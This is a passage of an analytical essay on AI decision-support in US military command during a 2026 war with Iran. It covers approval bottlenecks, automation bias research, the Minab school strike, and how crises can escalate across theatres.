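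In DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, credits AI with sifting data in seconds and says people always make the final decision to strike. CSIS says the number of strikes on the first day was ten times what was possible before Maven. It also says that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 matched one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff.

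| Claim | What it probably measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Days to seconds (Stanley) | Getting from data to a possible target | Approval and coordination |
| Weeks to hours (Stanley) | Agreeing on targets, timing and weapons | Time spent judging each target |
| Hours or days to seconds (Cooper, in DefenseScoop) | Sifting data | The final decision to strike |
| Ten times as many targets in a day (CSIS) | Strikes carried out | When people chose the targets |
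| 20 people instead of 2,000 (CSIS) | Staff needed for similar results | How long the commander deliberated |

None of these claims gives the time a commander spent deciding.

### Three theatres and one approver

Faster staff work can slow decisions if all the requests go to the same person. Suppose one senior officer approves requests from several theatres, each of which sends four an hour. If each request takes five minutes on average, the officer can handle 12 an hour. These numbers are illustrative, although four an hour is close to the average for dynamic targets in the war with Iran.

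If requests arrive at random and some take longer to decide than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from a request's arrival to the decision:

T = 1/(m − a),

where a is the number of requests arriving per hour. With one theatre, T is 1/(12 − 4) of an hour, or 7.5 minutes. A second theatre raises a to 8 and doubles the time to 15 minutes. With three theatres, a equals m and the backlog never settles. Twelve requests an hour against a capacity of twelve may look balanced, but the officer cannot save up quiet minutes for busy ones, so the time lost in every lull adds to the backlog later.

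Better software could make each staff 25% more productive. If two theatres each send five requests an hour instead of four, commanders' average wait for an answer doubles again, from 15 minutes to 30. The formula may underestimate the wait, because it is based on requests arriving independently. A crisis in one theatre can set off activity in another, so their busiest hours may coincide.

To get back to 7.5 minutes with three theatres, the officer would have to handle 20 requests an hour, spending three minutes on each instead of five. A headquarters that recorded only the total time would see no difference from when it had one theatre, even though the officer was spending 40% less time on each request.

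*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), a general analysis of AI agents in organisations, argues that when requests far outnumber what reviewers can check, reviewers increasingly rely on indirect signals instead of understanding the requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before anything fails. Neither work includes measurements from military headquarters, and how well people check machine advice is a separate question from how long they have to check it.

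### Whether commanders get more time to think

Supporters of these tools often say that faster staff work gives people more time for judgement. Breaking Defense describes the Pentagon's aim as "freeing up the humans to strategize", and a Canadian officer at DASH 3 hoped to spend more time on "the human aspects of warfare".

AI can give a commander more time to decide when events set the deadline. If a missile launcher will drive away in 20 minutes and the staff needs 16 to produce options, the commander has four minutes to choose. If software produces the options in eight seconds, the commander has almost the full 20. Likewise, in the ten-hour example, a commander who still has ten hours could spend nearly all of them thinking instead of two.

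But a commander might start on the next decision as soon as the last one is made. At 2.08 hours each, the commander could make nearly five decisions in the ten hours that one used to take. Each would still get two hours of thought, but the commander would spend 9.6 of the ten hours judging, up from two, and have almost no time to rest or think about the war as a whole.

The public evidence suggests that the time AI saves goes more towards extra output than extra thought. Sochia's team used its saved time to complete more taskings. After DASH 2, Ohlund said that the volume of options would let commanders carry out several kill chains at once. During the war with Iran, Hegseth described troops who wanted "everything faster" and a higher operational tempo, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth impressed with Centcom troops, 'wartime speed' during Epic Fury* (2026). Commanders have good military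 reasons to favour speed, since a slower force may miss its chance to hit a launcher or let an enemy recover. However, no published result from the sprints or the war compares how long commanders deliberated with and without the software.

AI's effect on decision time may also differ by level of command. A theatre commander who gets a plan in five minutes may have the rest of the morning to consider it. But if three theatre commanders then send Washington their requests before lunch instead of over several days, the secretary has less time for each.

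### More approvers, fewer requests

The simplest remedy is a second approver. If two equally fast officers share one queue from all three theatres, the average time falls to about 6.7 minutes, shorter than one officer could manage with a single theatre. If one officer instead took one theatre and the other took two, the average would be 12.5 minutes, because one officer would often be idle while requests waited for the other.

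Two approvers can also promise the same aircraft twice. If they need two extra minutes per request to check with each other, the average rises to nearly 14 minutes and much of the benefit disappears. Software is well suited to keeping a shared record of what each has promised, which would save some of that time. For transfers of forces between commands, though, adding staff can speed up only the preparation, because the law leaves the decision to the secretary.

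Delegation reduces the number of requests instead. With three theatres, letting local commanders settle two-thirds of the requests would cut arrivals from 12 an hour to four and bring the average time from request to decision back to 7.5 minutes. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the easiest requests to delegate are usually the quickest to decide. If the rest took ten minutes each to decide, the average would be 30 minutes.

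Hegseth said on the third day of the war with Iran that American forces were fighting with "maximum authorities", which suggests that commanders had wide freedom to approve strikes themselves. Forces could hardly have struck 340 targets a day if Washington had needed to approve each one. But it is hard to tell which decisions are local, because interceptors fired to protect one base come out of a stock that other theatres share. One answer is to let a commander fire up to an agreed number of interceptors without asking, and require approval only beyond that. Senior leaders would then make the trade-off between theatres once, in advance, when they have time to argue about it.

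*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which deals with human review of AI output in general, recommends limiting how much reaches the reviewers, but warns that an AI filter can make the same kinds of errors that reviewers are supposed to catch, while a human one uses up the time it was supposed to save. A fixed quota avoids both problems because nobody has to judge a request to count it. Two requests an hour from each of three theatres would bring the average down to about ten minutes for those that got through. Each headquarters would have to decide which of its requests mattered most, and the others would wait in the theatre or go unanswered. A headquarters in a real emergency would need a way around its quota, which would give every headquarters a reason to call its own request an emergency.

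## How well people check machine advice

Even when the queue is short, an officer who has nothing to compare a recommendation with, or who cannot realistically refuse it, gains little from having five minutes to check it. People may also trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, leads people to act on bad advice (an error of commission) or to miss something because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement.

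### What human approval assumes

Human approval is a safeguard only if the approver has enough time and an independent source of information, understands the system's limits, has the authority to refuse, and is not under pressure to keep pace. All five conditions are harder to meet when one person or staff serves several theatres.

An officer with five minutes to judge each request will judge less well when each comes from a different theatre. Turning from the Gulf to the Baltic means recalling another map, another adversary and other rules of engagement, which set out when units may use force. A crew might be free to fire on any aircraft it has identified as an enemy's in a theatre at war, but have to wait for signs of an attack in a theatre at peace. The Pacific's working day also falls during Washington's night, so someone who approves requests for every theatre will be tired when handling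 some of them.

An officer in the theatre can check a recommendation by phoning a unit or asking for another drone pass, but a distant staff may have only the platform that produced it. Opening a second screen doesn't help if both screens draw on the same database.

The system's limits also differ between theatres, since a detector trained in one can fail in another. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) note in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that such a decline in performance is not always easy for users to see.

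A small calculation shows why this matters to the person approving. Suppose an officer and a tool each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vehicle is a missile launcher. The officer is right 80% of the time, the tool 90%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the tool is right is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%,

so the officer should usually give way. If the tool's accuracy falls to 70% in another theatre, the figure drops to 37%, and the officer should usually hold firm, although the screen looks the same. But the officer may know that theatre less well too. If the officer's accuracy there is only 60%, the tool is again the better bet, at 61%. Nobody can apply this rule without knowing how accurate both are in each theatre.

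The approver's authority to refuse may be weaker in practice than on paper. A colonel in Washington may hesitate to overrule a theatre staff who know the region far better. Accepting the advice can also feel safer. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people feel less guilt about a bad outcome because they can share the blame with the machine or the chain of command.

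Some military thinkers want approvers to work faster. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, calls for command structures that exercise "human authority at machine speed". Annett would keep people in direct control of decisions that risk escalation and let them supervise more loosely elsewhere. This division is reasonable, but the essay has no data on whether people can switch between the two. A staff that has approved strikes in the Gulf every few minutes all night may decide just as quickly on a border incident in Europe, where waiting would be safer.

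### Experiments with wrong advice

The published experiments test people on one task in one setting, so they don't measure how much switching between theatres impairs performance. They do show how readily people accept wrong advice.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The survey dates from 2022,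 before chatbots were widely used, so many more people may now know a little about AI.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Participants learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers they saw advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

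The main analysis covers the easier aircraft, for which a careful look was enough to find the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, including trials in which the advice was good. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, as estimated from a statistical model.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for knowledge of AI and for practice scores, which were much higher among the cadets. But the two groups took the test three years apart and may differ in other ways. The cadets were about 22 years old and had never run a headquarters. The design also could not detect errors of omission.

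Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust, and in real life testing is a good reason to trust a tool. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An officer who hears that a system has passed extensive tests should therefore ask which theatre it was tested for, because the results may not hold in another.

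### When people reject good advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. These figures are probably too high, because the study counted advice as followed only if the person switched to it. The number of trials suggests that people who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed were counted as rejecting its advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the adviser.

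Better evidence of aversion comes from "Black Box Warfare", which tested a replica of a real AI targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong aversion to the AI's advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the advice reduced the aversion. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published what appears to be the researchers' own account, which reports no sign of automation bias but urges caution because this is a single study. Reducing aversion is an improvement only if the advice is sound, and people may be right to hesitate over a strike that would kill many civilians, whether a person or a machine recommends it.

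Advice can also have no detectable effect. Dobos and colleagues asked 81 Australian trainee officers to operate a remote gun in filmed scenes and to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of an object-recognition program, and some labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels changed the trainees' decisions by a statistically significant amount, though a sample of 81 could miss a modest effect. The researchers had warned participants that labels could be wrong, and participants could often see for themselves whether the person was holding a rifle or a camera. An approver thousands of miles away may not be able to see this, so the result is a poor guide to how a headquarters for several theatres would behave.

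People may not even look at the advice. The U.S. Army's *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* describes an older experiment with a game in which an AI always recommended the best move. Players had to open the advice themselves, and most of them played without it. Officers could also overlook a warning that they have to find in another window.

Senior American officers say their trust in AI depends on what the system does. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each rated nine imaginary uses of AI in a large war, with features that varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems, 0.68 for those that shared control with a person, 0.59 for fully autonomous ones, and 0.47 for those that put the most civilians at risk. Officers did not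 trust a system more because China or Russia had it too, which suggests that competition alone doesn't persuade them. The survey measured stated trust and did not test whether officers would catch a bad recommendation. Lushenko also notes that it could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

Researchers know much less about officers who work with language models. The US Army has tried such models in planning events and command exercises for several years, yet Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, call the models' true effect on human thinking and decisions "unexplored". The aircraft experiments can't fill this gap, because their participants could compare a wing with a guide. A campaign plan may read well and still rest on a false assumption that no guide would reveal.

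### Tired and hurried people

In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing everyone on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003, units operating the Patriot air-defence system made the opposite mistake of trusting the machine too much. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in which the system's automated identification failed, and three people died. The units usually relied on the automatic settings.

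The argument for machine advice is strongest where people are most likely to lose concentration, such as at the end of a 12-hour shift. Software is not affected by fatigue. It can compare every set of coordinates with a list of protected sites, or remind an approver who has just dealt with a war that the next request comes from a theatre at peace. Dobos and colleagues describe the optimists' view that such help could reduce unintended civilian casualties, because many mistakes in war come from too little information and time.

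However, a tired officer is also worse at catching the machine's mistakes. To reduce this risk, the officer can decide before seeing the advice, as in the aircraft experiments. The advice can then reveal a human slip without shaping the officer's first judgement. Deciding first takes longer, and the experiments did not compare it with showing the advice first.

### The strike on the school in Minab

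On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) is the fullest account, a Bloomberg investigation that draws on unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. It reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Other reports give totals above 170.

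The accounts agree that the target data was out of date. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had its own entrances, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The US military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that Central Command had created the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

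According to Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the New York Times also found that targeting staff had used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. Images of that age would date from around 2019, after the walls had gone up, so either the images were older or nobody recognised what they showed.

AI's role is less clear. The site went into Maven with the wrong classification, along with other potential targets, and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven let staff do in minutes much of the target-list work that had once taken hours. The officials said that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unknown. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at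 fault.

Earlier accounts also differ in emphasis. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites officials who told the New York Times in March that human error was to blame and that new technology was unlikely to have been the cause. Klare also describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Both accounts could be true, since software can pass on a wrong record that people failed to correct.

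Officials pointed to haste and staff cuts as well. The order for an overwhelming first day left less time to finalise each target. Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Such a review had become routine but was not mandatory, and it is unclear whether reviewers would have raised concerns.

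If the officials are right, some people counted on a check that the software did not make. That does not show that AI caused the strike, since a paper list drawn from the same database could have contained the same school. The public does not know how the site came to be recommended, what the people who approved it saw on their screens, or whether anyone asked for a newer image. The officials said the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for months, but it was still unpublished in late September. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon had also delayed a separate intelligence review.

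In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the finding is not binding. The White House dismissed the report, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. But Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have.

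### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Some evidence suggests that training helps. West Point cadets, who study AI and military decision-making, followed wrong advice less often than the public. But Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short course could do harm if it made people who know little about AI overconfident. Practice with reliable software may not help. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. Exercises could include deliberate errors typical of each theatre so that officers learn to recognise them, though none of these studies tested this.

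The evidence on what to display is mixed. Explanations reduced aversion in the Israeli study, but Kahn and colleagues cite another review in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. None of these experiments displayed uncertainty directly, though one came close with the label that described an adviser as tested or still in testing. A percentage would be more precise, but only if someone had measured it in the theatre where the tool is used. If a detector displays "90%" in both Europe and the Pacific but gets 90 answers out of 100 right in Europe and only 60 in the Pacific, commanders would see the same number despite four times as many errors in the Pacific. A note that nobody has tested the tool in this theatre might be more useful.

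Checking the machine's advice against a second, independent source is the best-supported safeguard. The review of explanations found that the most effective designs made people engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. In the Minab case, the analyst's note from 2019 was this kind of evidence, but it was in the wrong system. When operations span several theatres, the person who knows that a site has changed may work for a different command. The second source also needs its own evidence, such as a new image or a call to someone who knows the area.

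Some of this checking can happen without the approver. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* argues that targets must be verified at every stage, and that checks other than the human operator's are sometimes necessary. After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies, but there are no public figures on how many it misses. If officers come to treat unflagged targets as verified, it will encourage errors of omission.

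Requiring officers to write down their reasons has the weakest evidence, because none of these studies reports testing it. Writing a reason is meant to make an officer think about the case, but a hurried officer can paste in "consistent with available intelligence" or have a language model write something more convincing. A form would be harder to fill in thoughtlessly if it required the date of the newest image, one piece of evidence from outside the system and the rule of engagement that applies in that theatre. At two extra minutes per request, the form would also lengthen the approver's queue, so it makes more sense for requests to strike than for requests to move a camera.

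## How escalation can pass from one theatre to another

A well-checked order can still cause trouble in an unrelated theatre. An officer may approve the right target on fresh evidence without knowing how a rival on the other side of the world will interpret the bombers and tankers sent to strike it.

Vertical escalation means that fighting becomes more intense, for example when one side uses heavier weapons or attacks targets it had spared. Horizontal escalation is the spread of a conflict to new places. Either can happen without the other. When Iran targeted data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, the war reached more countries but stayed within Central Command's theatre. If the same war had led two coastguard ships to collide near Taiwan, it would have reached another theatre with hardly any violence. Governments sometimes widen a war on purpose, but a crisis can also pass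 to another theatre when the countries in the original dispute don't want it to. This can happen in at least four ways.

### Forces moved for one crisis look like preparation for another

Suppose the Pentagon sends bombers and refuelling aircraft to the Middle East by way of Guam. Chinese analysts see them gathering on an island that American forces would also use in a war over Taiwan. They can't tell which war the aircraft are for, so Chinese commanders put air defences on alert and fly more patrols. Pacific Command's staff notice the alert and send up patrols of their own. By then each side is reacting to the other's precautions much more than to events in the Middle East.

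*AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, explains why careful leaders can contribute to escalation. Governments need less confidence to take a precaution than to decide what an event means, so they tend to act before they understand it. But extra surveillance can look like a search for targets, and talks with allies can look like the start of a coalition. Each step may be sensible by itself and still change the situation that leaders are trying to interpret.

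Two days after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, President Truman sent the US Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait to keep the fighting in Korea from spreading. The fleet was meant to stop either side in China's civil war from attacking the other. Beijing called the move armed aggression against Chinese territory, and by the end of the year Chinese and American troops were fighting each other in Korea. The fleet was only one of several reasons China entered the war.

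A milder case comes from the war with Iran. In March 2026, launchers for the THAAD missile-defence system were moved from their base at Seongju in South Korea to Osan Air Base. Military Times' *Iran war may force US to shift missile defenses from South Korea* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that parts of the system were going to the Middle East. The Pentagon would not comment on specific movements. All six launchers were back by 21 June, according to sources quoted in a Yonhap report, *All 6 THAAD launchers return to Seongju from Osan* (The Korea Times, 2026), but interceptors or other parts may still have gone abroad. No rival seems to have mistaken the move for preparation to attack, but outsiders had to guess its purpose for three months, and the secrecy that protects forces on the move makes such guesses less reliable.

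AI adds more warnings, and sooner. A war elsewhere also makes each warning less informative, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1% of unusual military movements are real preparations for an attack. A tool flags 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. The chance that a flagged movement is a real preparation is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 8%.

If a war then begins in another theatre, aircraft and ships pass through at unusual times, and the tool flags 20% of harmless movements instead of 10%. The chance that an alert signals a real threat falls to about 4%. Leaders would therefore receive about twice as many alerts, each about half as likely to be real, at a time when they are already nervous.

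### A rival takes advantage of a theatre left thin

When forces leave one theatre for a war in another, a rival may see that they have gone and conclude that an attack would now bring fewer losses or be more likely to succeed. American planners have worried about this for decades. *The Demise of the “Two-War Strategy” and Its Impact on Extended Deterrence* (Trachtenberg, 2024) quotes a 1993 Pentagon review that recommended having forces for two regional wars, partly so that an aggressor in one region would not "be tempted to take advantage" of a war in another.

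The war with Iran revived the worry that fighting in one theatre could invite conflict in another. CSDS (2026), a research centre in Brussels, writes that the gaps the war left elsewhere create "potential windows of opportunity" for adversaries. Washington Examiner's *Iran war puts new strain on US efforts to deter China* reports that the carrier George Washington, normally based in Japan, relieved another carrier in the Middle East. Yeo (2026), in *The Iran war and America's widening strategy gap in Asia*, warns that scaled-back exercises could weaken deterrence on the Korean Peninsula.

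Others think a gap in the forces would not be enough to tempt an adversary to attack. Brookings' *Why lower munitions stocks won’t undercut deterrence of China* accepts that the shortages are a serious problem, but argues that a leader considering a step as momentous as attacking Taiwan would weigh a much broader range of factors. Zhang (2026), in *An Opportunity or an Illusion?*, adds that the Chinese military has no real combat experience, which could make Xi Jinping hesitate before taking on forces that have it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *How War with Iran Undermines Deterrence in the Indo-Pacific* (2026) sets out the argument that a show of American strength in Iran might even deter Beijing, but concludes the opposite.

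China has not attacked Taiwan, which fits the sceptics' view but can't prove it, because Beijing may not have wanted to attack in any case. When an attack does happen, its timing is also poor evidence. In October 1962 China attacked Indian positions in the Himalayas after months of clashes between Chinese and Indian troops along the border. The attack began two days before President Kennedy made the Cuban crisis public, yet it looks opportunistic because Washington and Moscow were close to war at the time.

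AI helps a rival notice when a theatre is thinly defended, since software can count the ships and aircraft at every major base from satellite images. An allocation tool can also help create that weakness if it treats the chance of attack as fixed. In the earlier example, a theatre with a 20% chance of attack received 67 interceptors and one with a 10% chance received 33. If the rival sees the thinner defence and the chance of attack there rises from 10% to 15%, the best split becomes 57 and 43, so the tool has sent about ten interceptors too many to the first theatre. It would detect the mistake only if it had a model of how the rival reacts.

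### Rival systems react faster than leaders can signal

Suppose two rivals each respond to the other's latest move, and a message from one leader takes three hours to reach the other and be understood. If each response takes two hours, only one can happen before the message is understood. If software cuts the response time to ten minutes, there is time for 18. A person could still approve each one, since ten minutes is long enough to accept a recommendation, but they would not have time to find out what the other side meant.

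*Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, argues that designers will build military AI to maximise the chance of winning, and that each side's best immediate move may be to escalate even though both end up worse off. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, also list escalation as a way these systems could fail, because software that optimises a tactical result may give too little weight to its political consequences. Experiments with language models in simulated crises have begun to test these concerns.

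Links between theatres make an escalating exchange harder to stop. Jamming in the Baltic might lead European Command's software to recommend more satellite coverage and a higher state of readiness for cyber units that also support the Pacific. A phone call that settled the Baltic incident would not by itself undo those changes, and leaders might not know about them.

There is no documented military case, so the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law takes its main example from finance. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index briefly fell by more than 9%, much of it within minutes, as trading programs sold rapidly to one another. Some human investors made the fall worse by selling too. The crash shows that programs can together produce a result none of their owners wanted. It is weaker as a forecast of war because the trading programs acted on their own, whereas decision support systems only advise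 and a commander can wait.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes treaties that would make all sides' AI systems pause or scale back offensive action if a measure of escalation rose too quickly, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too fast. The measure might include the number of fronts, so it would reflect a conflict's spread as well as its violence. But war has no equivalent of an exchange to enforce the pause, and the Center accepts that an aggressor might achieve its aims without triggering it. A pause that applied everywhere would also let a country stop its enemy's operations in one theatre by provoking an incident in another.

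Two false alarms show the value of having time to reconsider. In 1983 Soviet warning systems indicated an incoming missile attack, and in 1995 Russian leaders had to work out whether a scientific rocket launched from Norway was a threat. Neither warning led automatically to a counterattack. RSIS cautions that these episodes do not show that AI will cause similar crises.

### Strikes on targets that also serve nuclear forces

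Some military equipment serves both conventional and nuclear forces. Early-warning satellites detect missiles whatever warhead they carry, and many bombers can carry either kind of weapon. Suppose a country attacks a rival's radar to help its own aircraft get through in one theatre, and the radar also watches for nuclear missiles from another direction. The rival now has a gap in its warning and can't rule out that the attacker meant to create it. It might disperse its nuclear forces to make them harder to hit. Countries that face those forces in other theatres would see them move without knowing why.

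In June 2025, Ukraine used drones to attack Russian air bases, damaging bombers as far away as Siberia. Russia had used aircraft of these types to launch conventional missiles at Ukraine, but they are also part of its nuclear force. Russia's visible response consisted of large conventional missile and drone attacks. A strike on such aircraft therefore need not lead to nuclear use, though one case is little evidence of how a government would react if it feared that a nuclear attack was coming.

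Iran may have hit equipment that had no nuclear mission but mattered in more than one theatre. Military Times reports that CNN's analysis of satellite images suggests Iranian strikes targeted American missile-defence radars in the Middle East, including some associated with THAAD batteries. The US Army has few of these batteries, so a radar lost in the Gulf could have to be replaced with one from another theatre.

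The effect of AI here depends largely on the database. Software that ranks targets by military value will put such a radar near the top because so many of the enemy's forces rely on it. If the record lists it only as an air-defence radar, the software will not flag the danger and the approver will not see it. The software could hold back every target on a list of sensitive sites until Washington approved the strike, but the list would always be incomplete because countries keep much of their nuclear command system secret.

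### A two-theatre reaction model

In the 1930s Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician who also pioneered weather forecasting, described arms races with a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g and dy/dt = lx − by + h.

Here x and y are the armaments of two countries, k and l are how strongly each reacts to the other, a and b are the restraint that comes from cost, and g and h are standing grievances. The arms race stabilises if restraint outweighs reaction (ab > kl) and otherwise escalates without limit.

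The same idea works for two theatres. What follows is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let A and B be the number of hostile or precautionary actions in each theatre, counting both sides together. In the next round, each action provokes an average of 0.7 further actions in its own theatre and c in the other:

A′ = 0.7A + cB and B′ = cA + 0.7B.

If c is zero, ten actions lead to 7, then 4.9, and the crisis dies out. With a link between the theatres, adding the two equations gives

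A′ + B′ = (0.7 + c)(A + B),

so the total shrinks if 0.7 + c is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. With c = 0.2 the factor is 0.9 and the pair calms down. With c = 0.4 it is 1.1 and the crisis grows, although each theatre alone would have calmed.

| Round | A, B and total if c = 0.2 | A, B and total if c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 0, total 10 | 10, 0, total 10 |
| 1 | 7, 2, total 9 | 7, 4, total 11 |
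| 2 | 5.3, 2.8, total 8.1 | 6.5, 5.6, total 12.1 |
| 3 | 4.3, 3.0, total 7.3 | 6.8, 6.5, total 13.3 |
| 10 | 1.7, 1.7, total 3.5 | 13, 13, total 25.9 |

A commander in the first theatre would find the growing crisis hard to recognise. Activity there falls from 10 to 7 to 6.5 over the first two rounds, so a screen that covered only this theatre would show the crisis calming down. Activity does not pass its starting level until the eighth round.

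A third theatre makes a crisis more likely to grow. If each action provokes an average of 0.7 further actions in its own theatre and 0.2 in each other theatre, the total with two theatres is 0.9, and the crisis tends to die down. Adding a third theatre raises the total to 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1, so the crisis tends to grow.

In the model, faster reactions let a growing crisis get further before leaders have spoken, but they do not change whether a crisis grows or calms as long as 0.7 and c stay the same. In the 18 rounds that fit into three hours at machine pace, the growing pair goes from 10 actions to about 56, while the calming pair falls to 1.5. AI might also change 0.7 and c. Alerts about distant events could raise c by giving each command more to react to, or a good explanation of those events could lower it.

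The model counts a patrol flight and a missile strike equally, as one action each. It includes no chance events and no limit on forces, although real forces run out. Its numbers stay fixed, whereas leaders can change their minds, apologise or ignore a provocation. A firm response in one theatre might also deter action in another, which would make c negative. Nobody has measured 0.7 or c for any real pair of theatres, so the model can illustrate how a link between theatres matters, but it can't predict a crisis.

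### The case that AI makes wars less likely to spread

People misread one another long before they had AI, often because they knew too little, and Truman's fleet alarmed Beijing without any AI being involved. Software that covers several theatres could supply the missing explanation, for example by matching the tankers on Guam with a flight plan to the Gulf and an airfield there that is filling up. If this cut the share of harmless movements that the tool flags in the warning example from 20% to 5%, about 15% of alerts would be right instead of 4%, and leaders would receive far fewer of them.

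Earlier warning can also slow a crisis down. A government that learns of unusual activity three days ahead can ask an ally or telephone the other side before it moves a ship, while one with only three hours may have to move the ship first. Good warning should discourage opportunists too, since much of the appeal of attacking a thinly defended theatre is surprise. RSIS is concerned about warnings that come before understanding, but accepts that delay can carry unacceptable risks in some crises and that faster warning can strengthen deterrence.

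AI could also widen the choice of responses. A tired staff may offer a commander two military options and the option of doing nothing. Planning software can add others, such as pulling back a patrol or sending an unarmed aircraft, and quickly work out whether each is feasible. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* notes that some systems can pause an attack when they detect civilians nearby, which might prevent an incident that leads to retaliation.

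Keay argues in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that AI is best used to map the paths a crisis might take. Keay runs structured simulations hundreds of times under varying conditions to find out which conditions lead towards escalation and which contain it, not to predict what will happen. One simulation is of a war in 2035 between the United States, China and Russia in several theatres. Leaders could study a map of these paths in peacetime, when they have time to question it.

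DefenseScoop reports that General Caine, who hoped for a "global risk algorithm", wanted to use AI to see where tensions could rise and to find better ways to assess the "equation of response" across the armed forces, intelligence agencies and the rest of government. The second aim matters for escalation between theatres, because a tool that finds a dangerous place is of limited use if it can't also estimate what an American response there would set off elsewhere.

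This case is strong on what has moved and where it is going, but weaker on why, because a complete list of a rival's ships does not reveal what its leaders intend. It also assumes that commanders will use the time they gain to wait and ask questions. In September 2026 Caine told a conference that the side able to see, understand, decide and act first would have the advantage in a future fight, according to MeriTalk's *Caine Urges Joint Force to Adapt Now for Contested, Technology-Driven War*. That may be good advice once a war has started, but it is riskier in a theatre still at peace.

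RSIS offers a practical way to benefit from fast warnings with less danger. Before acting on an AI warning, leaders would ask whether the response is visible to others, can be reversed, creates commitments that are hard to undo, or narrows their later options. Pointing another satellite at a harbour raises few concerns under these questions, while sending a carrier from Japan fails them even if the warning turns out to be right.

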